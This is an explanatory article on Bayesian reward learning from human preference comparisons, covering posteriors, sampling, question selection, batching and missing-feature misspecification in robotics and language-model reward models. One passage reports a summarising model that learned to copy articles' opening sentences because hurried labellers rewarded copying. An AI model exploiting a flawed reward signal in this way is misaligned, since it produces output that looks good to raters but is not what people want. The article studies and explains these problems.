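# Bayesian reward learning from few human queries, and why it stops at small reward models

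## Learning a reward function from a person's answers

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from evidence the person supplies, instead of receiving the goal as a formula from a programmer. The evidence can be a demonstration of the task or answers to questions such as "which of these two do you prefer?" Bayesian reward learning assigns a probability to each of many candidate goals and updates the probabilities after every answer, which suits settings where answers are few. Researchers have mostly confined it to goals that a handful of numbers can describe. Neural networks can describe far richer goals, but researchers usually train them by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps until its predictions fit the data. This produces a single network, with no probabilities over the alternatives.

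### Why people do not simply write the reward down

A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour by how much the person wants it. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, an agent picks actions to get the highest total score it can, so it has no incentive to account for anything the rule leaves out.

Such a rule is easy to write for chess but hard to write for most things people care about. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, give the example of summarising an article. A good summary has to be true, but it also has to leave things out, and nobody has a formula for what to omit because that depends on what matters most to the reader. A rule for driving is similarly hard to write because it has to specify how much speed to give up for an extra metre of distance from the next car.

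One way around the problem is to have the person perform the task and then infer the reward function that would make the performance close to optimal. This method, called inverse reinforcement learning, depends on people performing well. Bıyık (2022) explains in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that they often don't. This Stanford doctoral thesis on teaching robots is the main source for the limitation at issue here. Someone who steers a many-jointed robot arm by remote control will move it clumsily, and the robot then learns from those clumsy movements. Even when the controls are easy, people may not act the way they want the robot to act. Bıyık cites work by Basu and colleagues which suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

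Judging behaviour is usually easier than demonstrating it, so the system can instead ask the person which behaviour they prefer. In the standard form of this question, called a query, the system shows the person two recorded examples of behaviour and the person picks one. In richer queries, the person ranks several examples or moves a slider to show how strongly they prefer one.

However, each answer provides little information. A demonstration supplies an action for every moment of the task, whereas a choice between two options yields at most one bit. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) attributes the large amount of data needed for learning from such choices to this limit. Researchers therefore try to choose each question carefully, which requires some measure of what the system does not yet know.

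### Trajectories, features and two kinds of reward function

The recorded example of behaviour is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. For a car, the states might be its position and speed at each time step, and the actions might be the steering and pedal commands.

Trajectories are long and awkward to score directly, so engineers usually reduce them to features, which are measured properties of the whole trajectory. The driving simulator in Bıyık's thesis uses four: the car's distance from the centre of the lane, its speed, its heading angle and its smallest distance to another vehicle. In a second simulated task, a robot tosses a capsule towards some baskets, and the features include how high the capsule flies and how many times it flips. A person chose these features by hand. Answers to queries cannot add a missing feature to the list, even if the person answering cares about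 it.

A parametric reward function is a formula with a fixed set of adjustable numbers, and learning means finding the numbers. In the simplest version, the linear one, the formula multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

R(trajectory) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

Only the reward weights w₁, w₂ and so on then need to be learned. Bıyık compares ways of asking questions in batches on seven simulated tasks, each with three to six features and therefore three to six weights. A neural network is also a parametric function, but with far more parameters. The main reward model that Gleave and Irving train to judge summaries has 417 million parameters.

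A non-parametric reward function has no fixed formula of this kind. The usual example is a Gaussian process, which starts from the assumption that trajectories with similar features deserve similar scores and lets the data determine the shape of the function. It can follow curves that a weighted sum cannot. (The name is a little misleading, since somebody still has to set how quickly similarity fades with distance.)

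### From a reward to an answer

People answer inconsistently, especially when the two options are close. To learn from an answer, the system therefore needs a rule that gives the probability of each answer under each candidate reward function. The common choice is the Bradley–Terry model. For two trajectories A and B, it gives

P(person prefers A) = exp(β·R(A)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))]

or, after dividing through by the numerator,

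P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[R(A) − R(B)])).

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 they pick either option with equal probability, and as β grows the probability that they pick the higher-reward one approaches 1.

Suppose a passenger's reward has two features, speed and clearance from other cars, both scaled from 0 to 1, with weights 1 and 2. Trajectory A has speed 0.5 and clearance 0.8, so its reward is 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1. Trajectory B has speed 0.9 and clearance 0.1, so its reward is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. The rewards differ by 1, so with β = 1 the passenger prefers A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. With β = 5 the probability rises above 99%. With β = 0.1 it falls to about 52%, and a single answer gives almost no information about the weights.

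The formula depends only on the difference in reward between trajectories, so adding ten points to every trajectory does not change its predictions. Doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so answers alone cannot distinguish a person with strong preferences from one who answers carefully. Experimenters therefore have to fix either β or the scale of the weights. In his comparisons of ways to choose questions, Bıyık generally sets β to 1 and caps the overall size of the weights.

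The model also assumes that the option with the higher reward is always the more likely choice. Bıyık lists this as one of the weaknesses of his own approach. He and his colleagues had found in earlier experiments that people facing risk consistently choose suboptimal actions, even when there are only two to choose from. Unlike random errors, a consistent bias doesn't average out over many answers, so a learner built on the Bradley–Terry model will interpret it as a preference.

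### One best guess, or a distribution over guesses

Given some answers and the formula, the quickest approach is to find the reward function that makes those answers most probable. This produces a point estimate, a single reward function with no record of how many others fit the answers nearly as well.

Suppose a host has twice seen a guest choose curry over pizza. The guest may like spicy food, avoid cheese, or prefer rice to bread. A host with a point estimate settles on the first explanation and serves a spicy cheese dish. A host with a posterior, which is the probability distribution over explanations given the evidence so far, keeps all three, notices that they favor different dishes for tonight, and can work out a useful question to ask beforehand. The same is true of reward functions. Gleave and Irving point out that several settings of a model's parameters usually make similar predictions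 on the training data, but their predictions may differ on new inputs.

Uncertainty about a person's answer can be epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of data, or aleatoric, meaning it comes from variation in the person's choices. If you offered tea or coffee to a new colleague you knew nothing about, you would put the chance of tea at 50%. You would give the same probability for an old colleague who takes tea about every other morning. A week of watching the new colleague would remove most of your uncertainty about them, but no amount of watching would remove your uncertainty about the old one. A system that can ask only a limited number of questions should therefore ask about the new colleague. To do so, it has to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, which it can't do from the 50% probability alone.

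The standard test of whether a model's stated probabilities can be trusted is calibration, meaning agreement between those probabilities and observed frequencies. Across the queries where a model gives 80% to one option, people should choose that option about 80% of the time. Gleave and Irving test this by sorting a model's predictions into ten bins by confidence and computing how often the predictions in each bin match the human choice. Their 417-million-parameter model does well on this test.

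Passing this test offers limited reassurance, because the test measures only total uncertainty. A model that assigns 50% to both colleagues is perfectly calibrated on tea, but its predictions don't show which of them to ask. Gleave and Irving find that their model is well calibrated overall, but that its estimates of epistemic uncertainty track its errors only weakly.

### What counts as few

The table compares the number of answers in Bıyık's studies with human participants to the numbers in early work on language models. Gleave and Irving report the language-model figures from papers by Ziegler and colleagues and by Stiennon and colleagues. These figures are historical and don't describe current practice.

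| Task | What the system fits | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving and tossing | 4 reward weights | 15 per person for each method of choosing questions |
| Mini-golf with a real robot arm | Gaussian process or linear function of 2 features | 15 per person for each method |
| Simulated driving and tossing, questions chosen in batches | 4 reward weights | 150 per person for each task |
| Continuing a text in a given style (Ziegler and colleagues) | Language model with a reward output | 5,000 in total |
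| Summarising articles (Ziegler and colleagues) | Language model with a reward output | 60,000 in total |
| Summarising articles (Stiennon and colleagues) | Language model with a reward output | Just under 100,000 in total |

In the batch study, the 150 answers were more than the tasks needed. Bıyık judged 70 enough for safe and sensible driving, and 100 enough for the tossing task to settle reasonably well. So "few" in robotics means between fifteen and the low hundreds of answers, all from one person about their own preferences.

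Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work. Fifteen answers at the same pace would take an hour and a quarter. Collecting many answers can also lower their quality. Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarising model that learned to copy an article's opening sentences, and they suspected that hurried labellers had rewarded copying because it was a quick sign of accuracy.

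Still, the rows are not a fair comparison. Judging summaries is much harder than weighing four features that an engineer has already picked out, and a network that judges summaries has to find its own features. The table shows how much the two practices differed, but not how many answers a network would need on the driving task.

### The claim under examination

Bıyık writes in section 5.1.1 of the thesis that his learning scheme was limited in practice to reward functions with few parameters because it is fully Bayesian. Many robotics applications may need more complex rewards, such as deep neural networks, which his techniques could not learn efficiently in either data or time. Other methods train networks by gradient descent, but "they often cannot give reliable uncertainties about the learned reward", which limits their use and makes it hard to choose good questions.

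This is better treated as several obstacles, because a fix for one could leave the others in place.

Bıyık works with reward functions that have only a few parameters, and most of his parametric experiments use linear ones. He says early in the thesis that the functions could in principle range from linear ones to neural networks, and he attributes the restriction to computation. Zhou and Biyik give a more specific reason. To score a possible question, the learner draws sample reward functions from the posterior, and the need for those samples kept the earlier work to low-dimensional rewards. The computational explanation can be tested, mainly with evidence on how sampling algorithms perform as the number of parameters grows rather than with data on human answers.

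Inefficiency "in data and time" covers two different problems. A better algorithm or a faster computer can reduce the time, but neither can get more than one bit from a two-way choice. If a network leaves more possibilities open than a weighted sum does, it may therefore need more answers under any learning method, Bayesian or otherwise. How many more is unclear, and the parameter count is a poor guide. The training set that Gleave and Irving use holds 92,858 comparisons, roughly one for every 4,500 parameters of their main model, and the model still learned to predict people's choices, helped by earlier training on a large body of text. Bıyık cites no experiment in this passage that enlarges the network while keeping the task fixed, so his remark leaves open whether data or time becomes the limit first.

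Bıyık's complaint about gradient-trained networks concerns other people's methods, and he hedges it with "often". Earlier in the thesis he makes a different complaint, that such methods usually give only a point estimate. Lacking an uncertainty estimate is a separate fault from having an untrustworthy one. Training several networks and seeing where they disagree provides an estimate, but its reliability has to be measured and may vary with the network and the task. His example also doesn't fit neatly into his distinction between gradient-trained and Bayesian methods, since it is Brown and Niekum's 2019 paper *Deep Bayesian reward learning from preferences*. Some gradient-trained methods evidently do aim at a posterior, at least over part of the network, and should be judged by how good that posterior is.

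## Bayesian learning with a handful of reward weights

Bayesian reward learning has worked best when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the weights, uses it to choose a question, updates it with the answer, and repeats.

### From prior to posterior

The prior is the distribution over reward weights before any answers. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) limits weight vectors to length 1 or less, since answers alone cannot determine the scale of the weights. The simplest prior treats all vectors within that limit as equally likely. Demonstrations can provide a more informative prior. Bıyık assumes in his thesis that the probability of demonstrating a trajectory rises exponentially with its reward, so even a clumsy demonstration is evidence about the weights. In his simulations of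 driving, landing a spacecraft and reaching with a robot arm, starting with a single demonstration made learning significantly faster.

The learner then shows the person two trajectories, A and B. Under a linear reward, only the feature difference ψ affects the answer. This is the features of A minus the features of B, and

R(A) − R(B) = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + …

The usual shorthand for this sum is w·ψ. With the rationality coefficient set to 1, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

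P(A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ)).

Once the person has answered, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(w | answer) = P(answer | w) × P(w) / P(answer).

Weights that made the answer likely gain probability, and weights that made it unlikely lose some. For a series of answers, the learner multiplies in P(answer | w) for each one. This assumes each answer depends only on the question and the weights. People who get tired, or whose tastes shift as they see more options, violate the assumption.

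Suppose a passenger's reward depends on speed and on clearance from other cars. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) scales each feature so that its variance across random trajectories is 1, and this example uses the same scale. The passenger is one of three types, all equally likely initially. A passenger with weights (1, 0) cares only about speed, one with (0, 1) cares only about clearance, and one with (0.7, 0.7) cares about both equally. The first question has ψ = (1, −1), so A is one unit faster than B and has one unit less clearance. The passenger picks A.

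| Weights | w·ψ | P(picks A) | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.244 | 0.49 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0.27 | 0.090 | 0.18 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.33 |

The products in the fourth column add up to 0.5, which is P(answer), and dividing each by 0.5 gives the posterior. This one answer shifts the probabilities but doesn't rule out any type. The balanced type stays at one in three because both trajectories have the same reward for it, so it would have chosen either one with probability 0.5.

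### Sampling instead of integrating

Dividing by P(answer) was easy with three candidates, but real weights vary continuously, so P(answer) becomes an integral over every allowed weight vector. A grid with 100 values per weight would need 100 million evaluations for four weights and a trillion for six.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of algorithms that avoid the integral by drawing samples from the posterior with a random walk through the space of weights. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm is the standard member of the family. In its simplest form it works like this:

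1. Start at some weight vector and compute its prior times its likelihood.
2. Propose a random step to another vector and compute the same product there.
3. If the new product is higher, take the step. If it is lower, take the step with probability equal to the new product divided by the old one, and otherwise stay put.
4. Record the current position and go back to step 2.

The normalising integral divides both products, so it cancels from the ratio and the algorithm never has to compute it. In the passenger example, a walk at (0.7, 0.7) accepts a step to (0, 1) with probability 0.090 / 0.167, or about 54%, and always accepts the step back. If the walk proposes each step as often as its reverse, in the long run it spends 49%, 18% and 33% of its time at the three candidates. The recorded positions serve as samples from the posterior, so an average over them approximates an average over the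 posterior. Bıyık and Sadigh use 1,000 samples.

How quickly the walk covers the posterior depends on the posterior's shape. If there are two separate peaks, the walk can stay on one for a long time and miss the other. A log-concave posterior can't have two separate peaks, because its logarithm never curves upwards. Multiplying functions adds their logarithms, and a sum of functions that never curve upwards doesn't curve upwards either. So if the prior and the likelihood of each answer are log-concave, the posterior after 150 answers is too. A uniform prior over vectors of length 1 or less is log-concave.

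To speed up sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the Bradley–Terry probability of answer A with

min(1, exp(w·ψ)),

which is log-concave. However, the Bradley–Terry probability is itself log-concave when the reward is linear, so the replacement isn't what gives the posterior its convenient shape. The replacement also changes the posterior. In the example it gives 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, because any weights that don't contradict the answer get full marks, and the balanced type catches up with the speed lover. The linear reward is what matters for the shape, and the argument doesn't carry over to a neural network, whose output is not linear in its parameters.

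Bıyık and Sadigh draw their samples with adaptive Metropolis, a variant that adjusts the random steps to the spread of the samples so far.

### What a question is worth

The learner now has to choose the next question, and for this it needs an acquisition function, a score that ranks the candidates. Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights, with entropy as the measure of uncertainty. For an answer with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is

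H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The information gain of a question is

I = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)],

the entropy of the weights now minus their expected entropy after the answer. This form is awkward to compute. The entropy of a continuous distribution depends on its normalised density, so the integral would come back for every possible answer to every candidate question.

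Bıyık and colleagues derive a form that avoids this. Entropy is an average of negative logarithms, so the formula above is the same as

I = E[log₂ P(w | answer) − log₂ P(w)],

where the average runs over weights from the current posterior and the answers that those weights would produce. By Bayes' rule, P(w | answer) / P(w) equals P(answer | w) / P(answer). Substituting gives

I = E[log₂ P(answer | w) − log₂ P(answer)] = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

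All the entropies are about the answer, which has only two possible values. H(answer) is the learner's total uncertainty about what the person will say. E[H(answer | w)] is the aleatoric part, which would remain even if the learner knew the weights. Subtracting it from H(answer) leaves the epistemic part. The same calculation distinguishes the new colleague from the old one in the tea-and-coffee case.

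With M samples w₁ to w_M from the posterior, the estimate is

P(answer) ≈ (1/M) × Σᵢ P(answer | wᵢ)

I ≈ (1/M) × Σ over answers Σᵢ P(answer | wᵢ) × log₂[P(answer | wᵢ) / P(answer)].

This takes one evaluation of the choice model per sample and per answer. Bıyık and colleagues generate 500,000 candidate questions from random actions and pick the one with the highest estimate.

Before the passenger had answered anything, the question (1, −1) looked like a coin toss to the learner, with an entropy of 1 bit. The speed lover and the clearance lover would each have answered with an entropy of 0.84 bits and the balanced type with 1 bit, for an average of 0.89. The question was therefore worth about 0.11 bits. A more extreme contrast, (4, −4), is worth about 0.58 bits, because the two single-minded types now answer almost without error. The question (1, 1), in which A is both faster and roomier,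 is worth less than 0.005 bits, since all three types will probably choose A. (A gap of four units on both features is a lot to ask of a real car, and the learner can only choose among trajectories that are physically possible.)

The ranking of questions changes with the answers. At the start, (4, −4) ranks above (3, −4), at 0.58 bits to 0.55. After the passenger has picked the faster car once, (3, −4) is slightly ahead, at 0.519 bits to 0.515. The speed lover is now the most probable type and the balanced type the next most probable, and these two would tend to choose different cars in (3, −4).

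### Looking one question ahead

The learner picks only the best next question, because finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. It is unclear how far this one-step rule falls short of the best sequence. Bıyık and colleagues give a theorem that it comes close, assuming a finite set of questions and no sampling error. But in the thesis, Bıyık says of a related scheme with ranking questions that choosing greedily by information gain is not always within a constant factor of the best strategy, and can do much worse in pathological cases.

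Both statements are probably correct. The theorem's proof treats the questions as a set, while the later remark concerns strategies that choose each question based on the answers so far, as the learner does. A question that is of little use now may become useful after a particular answer, and a one-step rule doesn't account for that.

The same issue affects the rule for when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost and stop once every question's cost exceeds its information gain. They prove this rule optimal by arguing that no later question can be worth more than the best one available now. That holds for a list of questions fixed in advance, but it seems doubtful when the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers, so the rule could stop too early. In their simulations, it stopped close to the best point on every task, after they had tuned the cost on 100 other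 simulated users.

### Volume removal and the question with identical options

Before information gain, the popular acquisition function for this kind of reward learning was volume removal, which Sadigh and colleagues introduced in 2017. It measures how much probability an answer is expected to strip from the distribution before renormalisation. When the learner multiplies the prior by the likelihood of an answer, the total shrinks from 1 to P(answer), so the answer has removed 1 − P(answer). Averaging over the possible answers gives the score

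1 − Σ over answers P(answer)².

This score is highest when the learner considers all answers equally likely. Maximizing it is reasonable if people never make mistakes, because an even split then rules out half of the possibilities. Bıyık and colleagues show that this approach fails when answers are noisy. With K options, the score cannot exceed 1 − 1/K, and a question whose options are all the same trajectory reaches that limit. The person can only pick at random, so each answer has probability 1/K under any weights and the learner gains no information.

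The passenger example shows the problem in numbers, using the original equal priors.

| Feature difference | P(picks A) for the three types | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), identical options | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.73, 0.73, 0.80 | 0.37 | under 0.005 |
| (1, −1) | 0.73, 0.27, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| (4, −4) | 0.98, 0.02, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

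Volume removal gives the useless question the same rank as the two useful ones because it uses only the learner's total uncertainty about the answer, without separating out the part that comes from the person.

Yet volume removal had worked well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser usually getting stuck at a local optimum, which was often a decent question, before it reached the useless global one. Even then, the options could be very hard to tell apart. In their example, a household robot is learning how fast to move, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal splits the range in half by having the person choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

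An "About Equal" button helps somewhat. Bıyık and colleagues model it with a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that the person can perceive. At δ = 1, the value in their simulations, a person facing two identical trajectories presses the button about 46% of the time. The three answers are no longer equally likely, so identical options no longer score highest. The threshold varies between people, but the learner can infer it alongside the weights. In another simulation, with thresholds drawn at random between 0 and 2, questions with the button still outperformed those without it, even when the learner didn't know the threshold.

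### Are the questions really easier?

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, driving, tossing a capsule into a basket, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past obstacles. They drew 100 random weight vectors, simulated a person with each, and measured the alignment between the learned and true weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it equals 1 when they point the same way. Information gain learned faster on all four tasks, with or without the button. Its questions also led the simulated people to give fewer answers that went against their own reward, especially early on. The number of wrong answers was only slightly lower than with random questions.

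These simulations favour the learner because every simulated person had a linear reward over the right features. The human study is a harder test. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve in the task with a physical Fetch arm. Each answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each criterion, in random order and without knowing which criterion produced each one. After every question, they rated how easy it was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

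Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that they could not distinguish, significantly more than information gain did for driving and tossing. At the end of those two tasks, participants watched one trajectory optimised for each set of learned weights and significantly preferred the one from information gain. This comparison excluded the arm task because optimising its trajectories would have taken too long.

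This is decent evidence that information gain is the better way to choose questions, but it isn't evidence for Bayesian learning over a point estimate, because both sides of the comparison used the same posterior. Before the questions began, the experimenters also asked participants to rank the features by importance to encourage consistent answers, which helped them somewhat to behave like the model. The calculation of which questions are easy depends entirely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Bıyık and colleagues name as the main limitation of their approach.

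### Asking ten questions at a time

Choosing questions one by one is slow because each answer changes the posterior, so the learner must rerun the sampler and search for another good pair of trajectories while the person waits. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore generate questions in batches of ten and update the posterior only after the person has answered all ten. The table gives their average time to generate one question. The batch figures are for successive elimination, the best of their four batch methods.

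| Simulated task | Reward weights | One at a time | In batches of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 4 | 79.2 s | 5.5 s |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 177.4 s | 4.1 s |
| Mountain car | 3 | 96.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Swimmer | 3 | 188.9 s | 4.1 s |
| Tossing | 4 | 149.3 s | 3.9 s |

At these speeds, generating 150 questions about tossing would take more than six hours one at a time and about ten minutes in batches. Across the four batch methods, times range from 3.8 to 5.7 seconds per question. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) repeats the measurement with information gain as the criterion and reports 36 to 146 seconds per question without batching and 3 to 4 seconds with it. The batch figures are averages over ten questions, so the person waits about half a minute and then answers ten in a row.

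The comparison is biased toward batching because the one-at-a-time learner searched a continuous space of trajectories, while the batch learner picked from a list of 500,000 random pairs generated in advance. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge this, but argue that the one-at-a-time learner would still be slow with a ready-made list because it has to run the sampler and the search for every question.

Much of the delay in producing questions at this scale seems to come from searching for trajectories, not from the number of weights. Swimmer was the slowest task with only three weights, while the lunar lander has six. In the 2024 experiments, the one-at-a-time learner could not produce questions for the robot arm in a reasonable time, which Bıyık and colleagues attributed to the arm's large action space. Even the driving task requires a search over 20 steering and acceleration values, ten for each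 trajectory. The timings are therefore weak evidence about how posterior sampling would scale to more weights.

Batching requires more answers, because the learner cannot use the answer to one question to choose another in the same batch. If it takes the ten highest-scoring questions, it may also ask nearly the same thing ten times. Searching every possible batch is infeasible, since there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten questions from a shortlist of 200. Bıyık and Sadigh try several shortcuts. One groups the shortlist into ten clusters of similar questions and takes the most central question from each, and a variant does this only for questions on the outer edge of the shortlist. Successive elimination repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and discards the one with the lower score until ten are left.

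The 2024 paper adds a more principled method, the determinantal point process, which is a probability distribution over batches that favours variety. With its default settings, a batch of two questions with scores q₁ and q₂ gets a probability proportional to

q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²),

where s is the similarity of the two questions, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Two excellent but identical questions get zero. For larger batches a determinant takes the place of this formula, and the learner adds one question at a time, always the one that raises the determinant most. In tests with 100 random reward functions per task and simulated people who made no errors, Bıyık and colleagues found that this method learned fastest on four of five tasks. Successive elimination won on the lunar lander.

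In the linear system, where simulated people answered with noise, choosing questions one at a time required the fewest, choosing them in batches required more, and choosing them at random required the most. But on the lunar lander and tossing tasks, the one-at-a-time learner did poorly because its search through continuous trajectories failed to find good questions. Bıyık and Sadigh also prove that two of their batch methods eventually remove nearly as much volume as the best possible strategy. This guarantee is weak because a question with identical options removes the most volume.

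### Ten people, 150 questions per task

Bıyık and Sadigh then tried batches on ten people who had never used the simulations. The instructions for driving were to aim for safety and efficiency, while for tossing, participants could choose either of two baskets as the target. The experimenters judged qualitatively that 70 answers sufficed for driving and 100 for tossing, by watching the behaviour that the learned weights produced rather than testing the weights on fresh answers. The study scored questions by volume removal because it predates *Asking Easy Questions*. With information gain, fewer answers might well have sufficed.

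Most of the ten drivers ended up with similar weights. The two exceptions were one who preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and one who regarded some collisions as near misses and would accept them to keep up speed. The posterior over the weights stayed wider for these two than for the rest, as it did in the tossing task for people who weren't sure how to compare throws that landed between the baskets. A point estimate would not have shown this uncertainty. The width of the posterior doesn't identify the cause, though, because an undecided person can look much like one who cares about something outside the four features.

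## What a linear reward leaves out, and the Gaussian process alternative

A weighted sum of features cannot represent a reward that rises and then falls as a feature increases, because each feature has a single weight. It also leaves out anything the person cares about that isn't on the feature list. A Gaussian process can represent a reward that rises and falls, but it also leaves out anything missing from the list.

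### Preferences that a weighted sum cannot express

Suppose a passenger prefers moderate speeds to slow or fast ones. A linear reward with speed as its only feature can represent only that faster is better, that slower is better, or that speed doesn't matter. Choosing medium over slow raises the speed weight, and choosing medium over fast lowers it by the same amount. After a hundred such answers, the posterior is narrow and centred on zero, so the learner treats the passenger as indifferent to speed despite their firm preference.

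Engineers usually get around this by building the curve into the feature. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) uses a "keeping speed" feature equal to −(speed − 1)², which is highest at a speed of 1. The weight then measures how much a driver minds leaving that speed. But someone had to choose that speed, and it is the same for every driver.

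*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with no obvious fix. A robot arm plays a kind of mini-golf with eight targets, and only the person knows what each target is worth. The features are the speed and angle of the shot. A linear reward is always highest near a corner of the region the robot can reach, so it can't be highest at a target in the middle. The distances to the targets would work as features, but the robot doesn't have their locations.

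### How a posterior becomes confident and wrong

A missing feature can do more damage because it may be undetectable from the answers. Suppose a passenger cares only about smoothness, with a weight of 1, and the learner's only feature is speed. In every query, one trajectory is one unit faster and one unit less smooth than the other, perhaps because the fast trajectories in the simulator also brake hard. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the passenger picks the slower, smoother one 73% of the time.

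The learner starts with five equally likely speed weights: −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The correct one is 0. The last column of the table gives the learner's prediction for a new kind of choice, between a fast, smooth motorway and slow, jerky traffic. The passenger would choose the motorway 73% of the time.

| Answers so far | Slower option chosen | Probability that the weight is negative | Probability that the weight is 0 | Predicted chance of choosing the motorway |
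|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 70% | 24% | 31% |
| 20 | 15 | 94% | 5% | 25% |
| 100 | 73 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 27% |

The learner becomes almost certain that the passenger dislikes speed, and its prediction for the motorway is worse after 100 answers than before the first. A calibration test on similar queries would not reveal the problem, because the learner gives the slower option a 73% chance and the passenger picks it 73% of the time.

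Bayes' rule cannot correct the error because it only moves probability among the candidates in the prior. The five probabilities add up to 1 even if all five candidates fit badly, so a posterior over weights does not measure uncertainty about the feature list.

Choosing queries carefully doesn't help either, because a query's information gain depends on its feature difference, which here is only the difference in speed. A query about the motorway would expose the mistake, but it has the same information gain as the queries that caused the mistake.

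### Looking for answers that no weights explain

If the learner asked equal numbers of both kinds of query, the passenger would choose the faster option about half the time. The posterior would then correctly settle on a speed weight of 0, but the learner would treat a passenger with clear preferences as if they answered at random. A learner can use this apparent randomness as a warning sign.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) builds a method on it. The robot infers the rationality coefficient β together with the weights, whose length is fixed at 1. A high β fits best if some set of weights explains the person's behaviour, but if none does, a β near zero fits best because it makes all behaviour equally likely, and the posterior over the weights stays close to the prior. Bobu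 and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence.

They tested this on demonstrations from twelve people, who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward used three features: efficiency of movement, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own body, which was not among the features, the posterior spread across all the weights and β fell to its lowest values, as intended.

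Then the experimenters changed the starting position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Here the smoothness problem occurred with real people. Other participants took paths that ignored the laptop, and adding their demonstrations lowered that confidence again. The method can therefore detect a missing feature only when some of the data break its correlation with the listed features.

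False alarms are also possible. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, but the best path under the robot's feature drops straight to the table and stays there. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor fit even though the robot already had the right feature. But all twelve demonstrations together recovered the correct weights.

In a second study, another twelve people pushed the arm to correct it while it moved. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were trying to correct. In those tasks, inferring β left the robot significantly closer to the desired behaviour than using a fixed β (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the difference was not significant. Inferring β helped because the robot ignored corrections it couldn't interpret, but the robot still didn't learn what the person wanted.

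Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β may also mean that the model of human choice is wrong, even when no features are missing. They also note that misspecification is harder to detect in a more expressive model, since some hypothesis will nearly always fit the data.

Comparisons probably make detection harder still, although Bobu and colleagues didn't test them. Some weights will agree with any single comparison, whereas a single demonstration can fit every hypothesis badly. A learner with four unrestricted weights can match any answers to four questions whose feature differences are linearly independent, because this means solving four equations in four unknowns. With such questions, no answer can contradict the model until the fifth, and even that contradiction may just be noise. A more flexible reward function can fit more answers before one contradicts it.

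### Learning the missing feature

A system could try to learn a missing feature instead of only detecting that it is missing. Katz and colleagues keep four hand-coded driving features and add a fifth, the output of a small neural network. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units and about 600 parameters in total. Its inputs are the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from the other car.

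Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 queries chosen for them and then 75 standard test queries. Katz and colleagues trained each driver's network on 70 of the first 100 answers and used the other 30 to select the best 5 of 40 training runs. Adding the learned feature raised accuracy on the test queries by 2% to 21% for every driver but one. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted best. The learned rewards also differed more from person to person. With the hand-coded features alone, the best trajectories for almost all drivers were nearly identical.

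So 70 answers can be enough to train a small network when four sensible features already do most of the work. The result says less about Bayesian learning, because only the weights on the hand-coded features had a posterior. Katz and colleagues trained the network by gradient descent after all the answers were in, and chose every query using the hand-coded features alone. No question was therefore aimed at what the network had yet to learn. (They also avoided information gain, which had produced a choice between a car that crashes repeatedly and one that leaves the road and reverses. They showed trajectories that were optimal under two different sampled weight vectors instead.)

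A learned feature is also limited by its inputs, so a missing input can cause the same kind of problem as a missing feature. One driver's network gave high values to positions just to the left of the other car, but it didn't distinguish being ahead of that car from being behind it. Its inputs included the distance between the cars but not which one was in front. When Katz and colleagues added an input for this, the new network showed that the driver preferred to be ahead.

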